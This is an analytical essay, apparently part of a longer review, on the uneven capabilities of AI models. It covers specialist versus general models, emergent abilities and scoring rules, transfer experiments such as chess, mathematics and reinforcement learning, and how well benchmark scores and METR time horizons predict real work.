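The chip company Nvidia has since returned to specialisation. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) left the weights of a general model, gpt-oss-120b, unchanged and built an elaborate procedure for generating, grouping and ranking its programs, which was enough for gold on the 2025 problems. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) changed the weights as well. Their contest model, a version of Nemotron-3-Ultra, scored 535.4 out of 600 on the 2026 problems under the contestants' limits on time, internet access and submissions, compared with 498.27 for the best human contestant. They believe that no AI system had beaten the top contestant on an IOI problem set before.

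In their earlier experiments on the 2025 problems, the fine-tuned Ultra model got 50.7% of the points with a single attempt per problem, while GLM-5.2, a general Chinese model, got 66.0% without this tuning. Ultra reached 502 points, or 84%, only with a procedure in which it submitted ten programs and used their scores to write better ones, for five rounds. GLM-5.2 might well have done better still with the same procedure.

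Fine-tuning also helped a weak model much more than a strong one. It raised the small Nemotron-3-Nano from 21.7% to 48.5%, slightly above the untuned Ultra, which is many times its size. Ultra gained only 5 points, though its training was shorter. Both models learned from solutions written by a general model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. A specialist of this kind is partly a cheaper copy of a generalist's skill, so its success hardly counts against general models.

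### Olympiad mathematics

In July 2024, Google DeepMind tested two specialist systems on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof wrote proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step, and AlphaGeometry 2 handled the geometry. Together they solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. People had to translate the problems into Lean first, and some solutions took up to three days.

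A year later, an advanced version of Google's general Gemini model and an experimental general model from OpenAI each scored 35 points, which was enough for gold. They read the problems in English and wrote ordinary proofs within the contestants' time limit of four and a half hours. By September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had also formalised OpenAI's proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, so a general model was doing the kind of work DeepMind had built AlphaProof to do.

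Mathematics is therefore the clearest case of general models replacing specialists. But developers also train the general models heavily on mathematical problems, because computers can check many of the answers. These models are general in the sense that the same model can also write a letter or a program.

### Where small specialists still win

*ChatGPT: Jack of all trades, master of none* (Kocoń et al., 2023) tested ChatGPT on 25 language tasks soon after its release. It could attempt all of them, but it scored about 25% worse on average than the best specialist systems. The gap was largest on tasks that were also hard for the specialists, such as recognising the emotions readers would feel. For GPT-4, the gap was smaller on some of these tasks.

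*LoRA Land*, a 2024 report from the company Predibase, compared specialists with a stronger general model, GPT-4. Justin Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned ten small open models on each of 31 tasks, producing 310 specialists. They used LoRA, a method that needs relatively little computing power because it trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The specialists scored 34 points higher on average than the untuned models and 10 points higher than GPT-4. GPT-4 still did better on some of the broadest tests, such as writing Python and MMLU. Predibase sells fine-tuning, so it had an interest in the result, but Martin Bucher and Marco Martini (2024) independently found that small fine-tuned models beat ChatGPT and Claude Opus at classifying sentiment, emotions and political positions in texts.

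All these general models are old, and current ones would probably do better, but there is reason to expect some of the gap to remain, as a study of a Chinese online hospital illustrates. In *Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals*, researchers fine-tuned MacBERT, which has only 0.1 billion parameters, to sort patients' requests into the hospital's categories. It beat Qwen2.5-7B, a general model, and HuatuoGPT-II, a medical one, though both were at least about 70 times larger. The researchers note that the comparison was unequal, because only MacBERT had trained on the hospital's data. But that training is the practical advantage of a specialist, because one hospital's rules about which requests count as prescription refills are an administrative convention that can't be worked out from medical knowledge or reasoning.

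A general model may therefore score low on such a task because it lacks information rather than ability. A new doctor would also sort the requests badly until someone explained the rules. A written guide in the prompt might help a general model just as much, and a comparison that leaves it out exaggerates the specialist's advantage. Some weaknesses in an uneven profile are therefore much easier to fix than others.

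#### Small medical models

Cost is another reason to build specialists. Google's MedGemma is a family of small medical models that can read images. In *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications*, MedGemma did better than much larger general models on several medical image tasks, and its smallest version cost 500 times less to run than the most expensive rival. MedGemma lost only a little of its general ability, so a model can specialize without becoming narrow.

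*PsychiatryBench* shows how misleading an average can be in such comparisons. MedGemma averaged 78.5% on a set of psychiatric tasks, close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 80.2%. It identified specific disorders better than nearly all the general models but was much worse at open-ended work. It scored 81.7% on treatment plans, while the strongest general models reached about 96% on tasks of this kind.

Other medical models have done less well. In *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support*, every medical model except MedGemma failed to beat several general models. The researchers warn against concluding that medical tuning doesn't work, since the models also differed in age, size and training. The same caution applies to nearly every comparison in this history. To find out what tuning adds, researchers have to compare the same model before and after tuning.

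#### Proteins, weather and chess

Specialist models have their most secure lead in tasks that don't mainly involve language. AlphaFold 3 predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules, taking in chemical sequences and producing the positions of atoms. Since February 2025, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has run an AI forecasting model, trained on decades of weather records, that produces maps of the whole atmosphere. The chess program Stockfish examines millions of positions a second. A language model that predicts one word at a time is poorly suited to any of these jobs, even if its training data includes a lot of text about them.

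These examples disprove the claim that general models beat specialists everywhere. They are weaker evidence against the claim about products, because a general model with access to a computer can run Stockfish and report its move. The customer then uses a single system that plays superb chess, although the moves come from a specialist program inside it.

### From preschooler to high-schooler

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the best-known summary of this period in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. In its first chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, he compared GPT-2 to a preschooler, GPT-3 to an elementary school pupil and GPT-4 to a smart high-schooler. He also measured the growth in "effective compute", which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in method. He expected it to grow as much again in the next four years, so he predicted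 another jump of the same size by 2027, which could lead to AGI.

Aschenbrenner calls the comparison with people "difficult and flawed" and notes that GPT-4 was uneven. He attributes most of its weaknesses to obvious handicaps, such as a lack of tools, and thinks the "raw intelligence" was mostly there. An August 2024 article in Lawfare listed his comparison of GPT-4 to a high-schooler as the first of his leaps of faith.

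The published results don't fit the school grades well. GPT-2 was very bad at writing summaries but could name the author of *On the Origin of Species*, which few preschoolers can do. GPT-3 scored 65.2% on analogy questions from an old version of the SAT, compared with 57% for the average college applicant, but it could almost never spell a word backwards.

GPT-4's exam results were even more uneven. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, it reached about the 90th percentile on a simulated bar exam, which people take after law school, but only between the 8th and 22nd percentiles in Advanced Placement (AP) English Literature and between the 43rd and 59th in the harder of the two AP calculus exams. Aschenbrenner wrote that GPT-4 did better than the vast majority of high-schoolers on everything from AP exams to the SAT. AP students are stronger than average, so GPT-4 would rank higher among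 all high-schoolers, but the gap between law and literature would remain. GPT-4 also scored 60 out of 150 on an American mathematics contest for students up to twelfth grade, but only 30 on the version for tenth grade and below.

A school grade is informative about a child because children's abilities develop roughly together. A teacher who knows that a pupil is in tenth grade can guess a good deal about the pupil's reading, arithmetic and ability to plan an afternoon. Giving GPT-4 a grade doesn't support such guesses, and it places the model on a single scale even though the separate results showed that a single scale doesn't fit.

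The label also makes the forecast look more precise than it is. Computing power can grow by the same factor again, but "another jump of the same size" has no clear meaning for intelligence, because school grades, like IQ points, have no fixed unit.

None of this refutes the trend behind the comparison, which is that each GPT model did better than the last on most tests. Aschenbrenner's more specific predictions did not need the school grades. One was about scores on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, so anyone could check it. In 2024 the best model got about 60%, and he expected models to pass experts within a generation or two. They did, and by August 2026 the best had reached 95%.

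## Experiments on whether skill carries over from one task to another

Each GPT model did better than the last on most tests, but comparing them doesn't show why, because OpenAI enlarged its networks, gathered more and different text, and changed its training methods all at once between GPT-2 and GPT-4. Scores would have risen whether models have a single underlying ability or many separate skills that developers improve together, the two possibilities Epoch AI describes. To tell them apart, researchers have to change one of these factors and hold the rest constant.

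### Chess from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4

At Sequoia Capital's *AI Ascent 2026* conference on 20 April 2026, Andrej Karpathy said that people had noticed a large improvement in chess from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and that some had attributed it to general progress. He disagreed, saying in his edited transcript, *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary* (Karpathy, 2026), that someone at OpenAI had decided to add a large amount of chess data to the pretraining set, so the model improved "much more than it would by default". In a fuller transcript, Sequoia Capital's *Andrej Karpathy* (2026), he says this was public information that he saw on the internet.

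He was probably thinking of an appendix to *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), an OpenAI paper on whether weak models can supervise strong ones. It confirms that GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games written out as lists of moves, and only games by players with an Elo rating of 1800 or higher. Elo ratings predict results from the difference between two players:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating) / 400))

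A player rated 1800 should therefore score about 0.91 points a game against one rated 1400, with a draw counting as half a point.

So the chess data existed, but that doesn't establish all of Karpathy's claim. The appendix doesn't give the number of games or mention GPT-3.5, which may also have been trained on chess. It also doesn't compare GPT-4 with a version trained without the games, which is the only way to show how much the model would have improved "by default".

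The same appendix has evidence that model size matters too. OpenAI gave 5,000 chess puzzles to models of several sizes from the GPT-4 family and asked for the best first move. Without any extra training on puzzles, the larger models found it more often. The models had probably all trained on the same games, in which case the difference between them must come from something other than the data.

It isn't even certain that GPT-4 plays better chess than GPT-3.5. In *Playing chess with large language models*, Carlini (2023) reported that GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a late version of GPT-3.5, could beat him, a casual player, and had made no illegal moves in at least a few thousand. GPT-4 couldn't finish a game against him without making a few illegal moves. Karpathy may have had earlier versions of GPT-3.5 in mind, but anyone who compared these two models would have concluded that GPT-4 was worse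 at chess.

The way people asked the models to play may be part of the explanation. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct continued the written record of a game, while GPT-4 was a chat model. Willison (2024) describes later tests in which three worked examples greatly improved a chat model's play. Having the model repeat all the previous moves before choosing the next also helped. Neither method teaches a model any chess, so GPT-4 may have had more skill than its illegal moves suggested. Willison also noted that no other company's language models had yet shown any talent for chess, and he thought OpenAI's added games explained this.

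An experiment by one hobbyist gives more direct evidence that training data matters. In *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation*, Karvonen (2024) trained a network with 50 million parameters, 3,500 times fewer than GPT-3, only on chess games. Within a day it played at about 1300 Elo and 99.8% of its moves were legal, and a version that trained for a few more days reached 1500. A language model evidently doesn't need to be large, or good at anything else, to play passable chess. This makes Karpathy's account plausible, though it doesn't measure how much of GPT-4's improvement came from the added games. Whatever that share was, people who inferred from GPT-4's better chess that it planned better in general were assuming a link that holds fairly well for humans but that nobody had established for GPT-4.

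### Abilities that appear suddenly

Developers often train models of several sizes on much the same data, so comparing those models comes closer to isolating the effect of size. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collects dozens of these comparisons. It defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Performance stays near chance as the models grow, then climbs well above it.

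| Ability | Model family | Size at which it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion parameters |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion |
| Answering questions truthfully (TruthfulQA) | Gopher | 280 billion |
| Judging whether a word means the same in two sentences (WiC) | PaLM | 540 billion |

GPT-3 did no better than chance on the WiC task. OpenAI suspected that the network's design was to blame and suggested trying a different one. Google's PaLM later succeeded with a larger network of the same basic design, which showed that a different design wasn't necessary.

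If abilities appear this way, models will be uneven at every stage, because each ability has its own threshold and a model of any size will have passed some thresholds but not others. Testers couldn't use smaller models to predict when a larger one would overcome a particular weakness. The thresholds depend on more than parameter count. Chinchilla, which has a quarter of Gopher's parameters but used similar training compute, also rose well above chance on MMLU. Wei and colleagues therefore treat emergence as depending on many correlated variables, including data quality.

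#### The effect of the scoring rule

A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps come from how researchers score answers. Their comparison is unusually clean because they used the same outputs from the same models and changed only the metric. When they scored addition problems by the number of correct digits instead of giving credit only for a perfect answer, the sudden jump became a gradual rise, according to Quanta Magazine.

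The arithmetic behind this is simple. Suppose a model gets each digit right with probability p, and its errors on different digits are independent. Its chance of getting all k digits right is

P = p^k

| Each digit right | All five digits right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 70% | 17% |
| 80% | 33% |
| 90% | 59% |
| 99% | 95% |

Raising accuracy on single digits from 50% to 70% adds 14 points to the score for whole answers, while raising it from 80% to 99% adds 62. A pass mark can produce an even sharper jump. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes an underlying score that rises steadily with the logarithm of a model's size. If the benchmark records only whether that score exceeds a threshold, the result jumps from 0 to 1.

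Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation. They found that small models were assigning increasing probability to correct answers while their accuracy was still near chance. But they thought strict scoring could not fully explain the jumps, because jumps also occur on classification tasks, where an answer has no digits or steps to get partly right.

Later results support them on that point. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) measures models by pretraining loss, which is how badly they predict the next word, and tests them on MMLU and a Chinese exam benchmark. Even the probability of the correct choice, which is a continuous measure, began to improve only when the loss fell below a certain level. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares addition models that differ only in their random seed, the number that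 sets a network's starting values, among other things. The results clustered into separate groups even on a continuous measure, with few models in between. Luck may therefore help determine whether a model acquires some skills, and a company that trains its largest model only once could not detect this.

The dispute remains open, and the two sides may be right about different tasks. Users' needs also matter, since somebody who asks for a sum has no use for an answer with only four of five digits correct. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) similarly argues that the choice of metric depends partly on what it means to master the task.

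The scoring explanation is the more hopeful one for uneven progress, because a tester with a finer measure could see a weakness shrinking before the headline score moved. It also means that some unevenness comes from the length of tasks. A model that is 95% reliable at every step will succeed on about 60% of ten-step tasks and 8% of fifty-step tasks. But neither explanation shows whether abilities have a common cause, because skills can improve smoothly for separate reasons, and a single general ability could pass the thresholds for different skills at different times.

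### Changing a task and keeping its logic

Researchers can also keep the model the same and change the task. A model that has learned the logic of addition should be able to add in an unfamiliar number system, while one that has mostly memorized familiar sums will do worse.

*Reasoning or Reciting?*, a 2023 paper by Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues, tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM 2 on eleven tasks, under both the usual rules and changed ones. One change was to do addition in base 9, where the digits stop at 8, so 27 + 62 is 100 rather than 89. Others included a version of Python that counts list positions from one rather than zero, and chess with the knights and bishops swapped at the start. The researchers added simpler questions to check that the models had understood the changed rule. GPT-4 was almost perfect at two-digit addition in base 10 and much worse in base 9. Across the tasks,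 models usually did better than chance under the new rules but consistently worse than under the normal ones.

*Embers of Autoregression*, published the same year by Thomas McCoy and colleagues, tested models without changing the rule of the task. One task was to decode a cipher that moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, a procedure that is the same whatever the message says. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when they were likely sentences and 13% when they were improbable strings of words. In a 2024 retest by the same group, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 decoded 92% of the most probable messages and 47% of the least probable. o1 did much better on both, but the gap in percentage points had not narrowed.

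The kiwi problem comes from *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple. They turned 100 school arithmetic problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. Scores fell even when only the numbers changed. A harder variant added irrelevant remarks. In the kiwi problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and the problem mentions that five of them were small. The correct total is 190, but a model that subtracts the small ones answers 185. Such remarks lowered the worst-affected model's score by about 65 percentage points and that of o1-preview, the strongest model, by about 17.5. Mitchell dates the result to 2025, but the paper came out in October 2024, so the models it tested are now more than two years old.

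Chess allows the same experiment, because different sequences of moves can lead to an identical position with the same best move. Carlini gave GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct puzzles with the moves from the real game, then the same positions with a legal but absurd history, and its success rate halved. He suggests that the model may have predicted a beginner's move because the absurd moves resembled a beginner's, or that the strange history may have made it lose track of the board. If the first explanation is right, the model had the skill but was doing what its training rewarded, which was predicting what a person would play next.

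Small changes in a prompt can also have opposite effects on similar models. In *Generalization or Memorization?*, Tang (2026) gave two general-purpose models of about 3 billion parameters chess puzzles with and without an extra sentence evaluating the position. The sentence raised the share of legal moves from 5.5% to 20.0% for OpenLLaMA and lowered it from 19.3% to 3.1% for RedPajama, even though both had trained on the same text. These models are weak and old, but a score that changes this much with one added sentence is a poor measure of how well a model knows the rules.

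All these experiments show that success on the usual form of a task depends partly on familiarity. They don't show that the models were only reciting, since a model that had only memorised sums would score close to zero in base 9. People are also slower and less accurate in base 9, and irrelevant details mislead schoolchildren too. To count the models' drops in score as jaggedness, researchers would need to know how much worse people do on the changed versions, and most of these experiments didn't compare the models with people.

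Newer models have stronger reasoning and more varied training, so the size of the old drops is a poor guide to them, but isolated failures of the same kind have persisted. In April 2026, Karpathy gave the example of someone who wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Leading models recommended walking because it was so close, though the same models could restructure a program of 100,000 lines. This anecdote can't show how often such failures happen.

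### Training on one subject and testing on another

The most direct way to find out whether skill carries over is to train a model on one subject and test it on others before and after. Maggie Huan and colleagues did this in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025). They began with more than 20 open models that developers had tuned for reasoning, and found that most of those that had gained in mathematics gained little elsewhere. Because these models differed in many ways, the researchers then trained one model, Qwen3-14B, on mathematics alone by two methods. They summarised the results with a transfer index:

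transfer index = 100 × (relative gain on other tasks / relative gain in mathematics)

A model that improves by 20% in mathematics and 5% elsewhere has an index of 25. If it instead gets 5% worse elsewhere, the index is −25.

One version of Qwen learned from worked answers and the other by reinforcement learning. Both improved at mathematics. The version trained by reinforcement learning also improved on other tasks, while the one that learned from worked answers often lost general ability.

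The two methods pursue different goals. For a problem x with a worked answer y*, and a checker that gives an answer y the reward R, they are

worked answers: maximise log p(y* | x)

reinforcement learning: maximise the average of R(x, y) over answers y that the model itself writes

Training on worked answers pushes the model to reproduce someone else's solution word by word, even if its own would have been correct. Reinforcement learning strengthens whichever of the model's own attempts succeed, so the model changes less. Huan and colleagues found that the model's internal activity and choice of words did shift more after training on worked answers than after reinforcement learning. However, reinforcement learning gives a model nothing to learn from if none of its attempts succeed.

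*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), by Tianzhe Chu and colleagues, found a similar contrast when the rules changed. Their model learned a card game that involves combining four cards to make 24, with every face card worth 10. In the test, jacks, queens and kings were worth 11, 12 and 13. Reinforcement learning raised success under the new rule modestly, from 11.5% to 15.0%, while training on worked answers lowered it to 3.4%. The researchers also found that some training on worked answers before reinforcement learning was useful, because it taught the model to answer in a form the checker could read.

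Worked answers may also prepare a model for transfer in other ways. *ChessArena* (2025) trained a small Qwen model on chess, first with worked answers and then with reinforcement learning. The worked answers prepared the model for significant gains after reinforcement learning on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. The order and combination of training methods therefore matter, and comparing the methods only separately misses this.

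#### From games to puzzles

Skill can fail to carry over even between tasks that look nearly the same. Tang trained three copies of a 25-million-parameter network to name the best move in a chess position, using positions from a different source for each copy. Tang then tested them on puzzles that end in checkmate within three moves.

| Training positions | Best move found | Legal moves |
|---|---|---|
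| 13.3 million from puzzles | 81.7% | 98.5% |
| 54,681 from games between chess engines | 2.2% | 28.3% |
| Both | 84.6% | 99.5% |

The network trained on games saw about 244 times fewer positions and could seldom make a legal move, so it had probably learned too little chess to have any skill to transfer. The result therefore doesn't prove that skill at games fails to carry over to puzzles. Tang acknowledges that it doesn't count directly against a larger model trained on many more game positions.

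ChessGPT, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on a broad collection of chess games and writing, found the best move 27.9% of the time. The puzzle specialist did far better with less than a hundredth of the parameters. A high puzzle score is therefore poor evidence of a broad understanding of chess, let alone of general reasoning.

#### From reasoning to chess

Reasoning models allow a looser test in the other direction, of whether training mainly on mathematics and code carries over to chess. In *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025), 44 models each played 30 games against an opponent that chose its moves at random. Reasoning models won 45.4% of their games on average, and the others won 0.7%. Much of the difference came from errors unrelated to chess, such as failing to give a valid instruction. The other models lost 71.9% of their games through such errors, compared with 24.4%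 for reasoning models.

Some of the improvement came from better moves. o4-mini blundered on 11.2% of its moves at a low reasoning setting and on 4.2% at a medium setting. The weights were the same, so the extra reasoning must have helped. Yet o3 at its low setting reached only about 758 Elo against a chess engine, slightly above the average player on a popular chess site. Kolasani and colleagues conclude that the models could not fully apply their strong reasoning in other fields to chess. This conclusion is about models from early 2025, and the models were not shown the game's previous moves, which earlier language models had relied on.

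*From General Reasoning to Domain Expertise* (Alsagheer, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compared six older models on 1,000 law questions and 240 reasoning items and inferred that transfer was limited. The study trained none of the models, and correlations across finished models can't show how learning law affects reasoning.

Together, the training experiments fit Thomson's picture of overlapping abilities better than a picture of entirely separate skills or of one general ability. Training in mathematics can improve other skills, which it could not do if every skill were separate. But the effect depends heavily on the training method, and training can even make other skills worse, which would be odd if it simply raised one general ability.

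### Proposed causes of jaggedness

Karpathy's explanation is that models improve most where a computer can check the answer and where laboratories care about the result. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), he describes reinforcement learning from automatically checkable rewards as a major new stage of training in 2025. Tests can check a program automatically, so a model can practise coding millions of times without a human judge. No comparable check existed for elegance. Karpathy complains that models write bloated, brittle programs and could not simplify a small project of his despite repeated requests. He suspects that their training did not reward simplicity.

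Models' strength in mathematics and code fits this explanation, but both are also valuable to customers and well represented on the web, so the pattern can't show that checkability is the cause. Most language models of early 2025 played chess badly, even though a computer can check a game perfectly. Checkable answers make practice possible, but a developer still has to provide the practice. Karpathy also thinks that people can make almost any task checkable to some extent, for example by having a panel of models judge a piece of writing. If he is right, this source of unevenness will shrink wherever someone is willing to pay for the checks and practice.

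The evidence that uneven skills can come from the choice of training data is stronger, because Karvonen and Tang controlled the data their networks were trained on. Their experiments show that the right data can produce an isolated skill in a very small network. The experiments can't show how much such choices explain a large commercial model's strengths and weaknesses, since companies rarely publish what they train on.

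A third proposed cause is the splitting of text into tokens, the words and fragments of words that a model receives in place of letters. This would explain why models miscounted the letters in "strawberry" and why GPT-3 could almost never spell a word backwards. Carlini found a clear case in chess notation, where "O-O" means castling on one side and "O-O-O" on the other. After an opponent castled with "O-O", the model continued with "-O", turning it into the longer move. Adding a space after the move fixed the problem, so the fault lay in how the text was divided, not in the model's grasp of chess. Tokens can't explain the car wash, though, where the difficulty is noticing that the car has to be there. Newer models count the letters in "strawberry" correctly, so developers can evidently train around some of these faults.

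### Whether models generalise worse than people

Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder of OpenAI, thinks the problem goes deeper than missing data or rewards. In autumn 2025, in remarks quoted in The Yale Review, he said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called this very fundamental. His view would explain why developers have to train models on so many tasks separately. If models could apply what they learn as widely as people do, practice in programming contests would also have taught them to write tidy code.

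Mitchell agrees that the failures are more than a list of gaps to fill, and says they arguably result from intrinsic limits of systems that learn by imitating language. People seek out information, act on the world and care about the consequences, while a language model passively predicts the next word. She also notes that GPT-4 did much worse on programming problems published after its training data ended, which suggests that it had seen the earlier ones.

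Her account of the cause is harder to test than her account of the symptoms. Nobody has trained the same model with and without a body or curiosity, so no experiment isolates what they add. She overstates the symptoms when she writes that skill at one task often predicts skill at similar tasks in people but not in AI. Models have surprising failures, but much of their unevenness is predictable. Zeng and Papailiopoulos could predict a model's unseen benchmark scores to within about four points, and ADeLe could often predict which individual questions a model would get right.

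Karpathy is more optimistic. He sees no fundamental barrier to improvement in areas such as code quality, and says the laboratories just haven't done the work yet. His view is compatible with Sutskever's claim, because a system that generalises poorly can still become good at almost everything if someone trains it on almost everything. They differ about tasks that nobody has thought to include in training.

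Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are the best recent evidence against Sutskever's view, because the model learned unfamiliar games in fewer moves than the human baseline. But OpenAI may have trained Astra on similar games, and the move count leaves out all the text the model had already trained on. The human players also brought years of experience and brains shaped by evolution, so which learned faster depends on how much of this prior preparation one counts.

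## Whether general scores predict performance at real work

An employer considering a model for some work needs to predict how well it will do that work, whether or not the model's skills share a cause. A general score is useful only if it improves that prediction. The first large experiment with professionals showed that an overall impression of a model can be a bad guide to how it will do on a particular task.

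### Consultants with GPT-4

The 2023 study by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, which introduced the phrase "jagged technological frontier", was an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Each consultant first did a task without AI so that the researchers could measure ability. The researchers then randomly assigned the consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short training in writing prompts.

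About half the consultants worked on 18 tasks that GPT-4 could do well, such as proposing a new shoe for a neglected market and planning how to sell it. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks on average and finished them 25.1% faster, and graders rated their work more than 40% higher in quality. Consultants who scored below average on the first task gained more than those who scored above average.

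The other half had to recommend which of a company's brands to invest in, using a spreadsheet and interview notes. The researchers designed this case so that GPT-4 would probably get it wrong. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the interviews contained details that changed the answer. Without AI, 84.5% of the consultants reached the correct recommendation, compared with about 70% of those who had GPT-4 and about 60% of those who had both GPT-4 and the training.

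The fall in correct answers comes from a single task chosen to produce it, so it doesn't measure how often consultants encounter such tasks. It does show that skilled professionals working in their own field could not reliably tell when to ignore the model. The measured effect sizes no longer apply, because current models are far better at combining a spreadsheet with a set of notes.

Later experiments have also given mixed results. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2025) studied 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble developing product ideas, and found that one person with AI did about as well as a team of two without it. The same year METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, gave 16 experienced programmers 246 real tasks from software projects they knew well, and randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each task. The programmers expected AI to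 cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI.

METR repeated the experiment with tools from late 2025 and estimated that returning programmers took 18% less time with AI, with an uncertainty range of 38% less to 9% more. By then many programmers were holding back tasks they did not want to do without AI, so the true saving was probably larger. AI may therefore have gone from slowing programmers down to speeding them up within a year. The programmers' misjudgement in the first experiment is harder to blame on old models, because they had used the tools themselves and still thought AI had saved them time.

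### How people guess where a model will succeed

People who lack a score for a task have to generalise from what they have seen. Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan studied how people do this in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024). They showed participants a question, revealed whether a person or a model had answered it correctly, and asked how likely that person or model was to answer another question correctly. They collected about 19,000 judgements on 79 tasks from two benchmarks.

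The judgements were regular enough for a computer program to predict. Someone who sees a correct answer in college physics expects correct answers in school arithmetic. Participants were fairly good at predicting other people and much worse at predicting language models.

A more capable model could do worse on the questions people chose to give it, especially when mistakes had serious consequences. Suppose a user gives a model only the questions it seems almost certain to answer correctly. A strong model answers 90% of all questions correctly, but its errors are scattered, so it also gets 90% of the safe-looking ones right. A weaker model answers only 60% of all questions correctly, but it fails where people expect it to and gets 98% of the safe-looking ones right. This user is better off with the weaker model, even though it would rank far lower on any general score.

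The experiment used benchmark questions and models from 2024. Real users also see hundreds of answers rather than one, and can learn how a particular model tends to behave. But developers now release new versions every few weeks, and what users learn about one version may be wrong for the next.

### Predicting how long a task a model can finish

METR's time horizons are the best-known attempt to express a model's ability in terms of work. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, gives a model the same tasks, and fits a curve:

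P(success) = σ( β · (log₂ h − log₂ t) )

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's horizon, β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the S-shaped curve that Epoch AI also uses in its index. The model has a 50% chance of succeeding at a task exactly as long as its horizon, and a better chance at a shorter one.

If general scores predict anything about work, they should predict these horizons. Ho and colleagues tested this with the capability estimates behind the Epoch index. They fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the horizon on about 60% of the models METR had measured, then predicted the rest. They did the same with single benchmarks in place of the index. They judged the predictions by

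R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average)

so that 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no better than guessing the average for every model, and a negative value means worse than that.

| Predictor | R² for time horizons |
|---|---|
| General capability estimate | 0.85 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 0.75 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 0.97, on about 10 models |
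| Median of 18 single benchmarks | 0.62 |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | Below 0 |

The general estimate beat most single benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, the natural choice for predicting software tasks, which did worse than guessing the average. However, the single benchmarks had far fewer models in common with METR. Six of them beat the general estimate, but none of the six shared more than 13 models with METR. With so few models, one or two large misses or a little luck can distort how well a benchmark appears to predict. The safest reading is that an average over many tests predicts more dependably than one test picked at random.

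An R² of 0.85 also allows larger errors than it seems to. If the models' horizons typically differ from the average by a factor of 8, the predictions would typically be off by a factor of about 2.2. For a predicted horizon of four hours, an error of that size would put the actual horizon at under two hours or nearly nine.

Part of the fit also arises because capability estimates and horizons both rose steadily from year to year. METR had found that the horizon of the leading models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025, so a model's release date alone would have predicted its horizon quite well. A harder test would be to predict which of several models released in the same month has the longest horizon.

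#### Horizons in different fields

A single horizon is based on the assumption that tasks that take people longer are harder for models. In July 2025 METR applied its method to benchmarks from other fields and found that the best models had horizons of about one to three hours or more on science questions, mathematics contests and programming. On tasks that required operating a computer through its screen, their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter, at around two minutes.

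The two-minute figure is now out of date. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a set of computer tasks that took it roughly 40 minutes each in simulations. But the 2025 comparison shows that a buyer can infer little about one kind of work from a model's time horizon on another. A buyer who read that a model could handle an hour of programming would have had no reason to expect it to fail at a three-minute task that required clicking.

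The assumption that models do worse on longer tasks does not hold for varied freelance work. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* grouped freelance projects by how long professionals had spent on them, and models succeeded about as often on the long ones as on the short ones. The models of the time could not transcribe music or test a video game by playing it, though both can be quick for a professional. They also finished some digital art and coding in minutes that would have taken a person hours. A model has no meaningful time horizon on work like this, because no task length separates what it can do from what it can't.

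### Results on tests of paid work

If a general score doesn't predict performance at a job, an employer can look for a test that resembles the work. OpenAI's GDPval, released in September 2025, has tasks from 44 occupations in nine sectors. One task, described in Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*, is to write a report for a police chief on buying new rifles. Experts compare the model's output with a professional's without knowing which is which. Scores more than doubled from GPT-4o in spring 2024 to GPT-5 in summer 2025, according to Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025). In December 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 matched or beat the professionals in 70.9% of comparisons.

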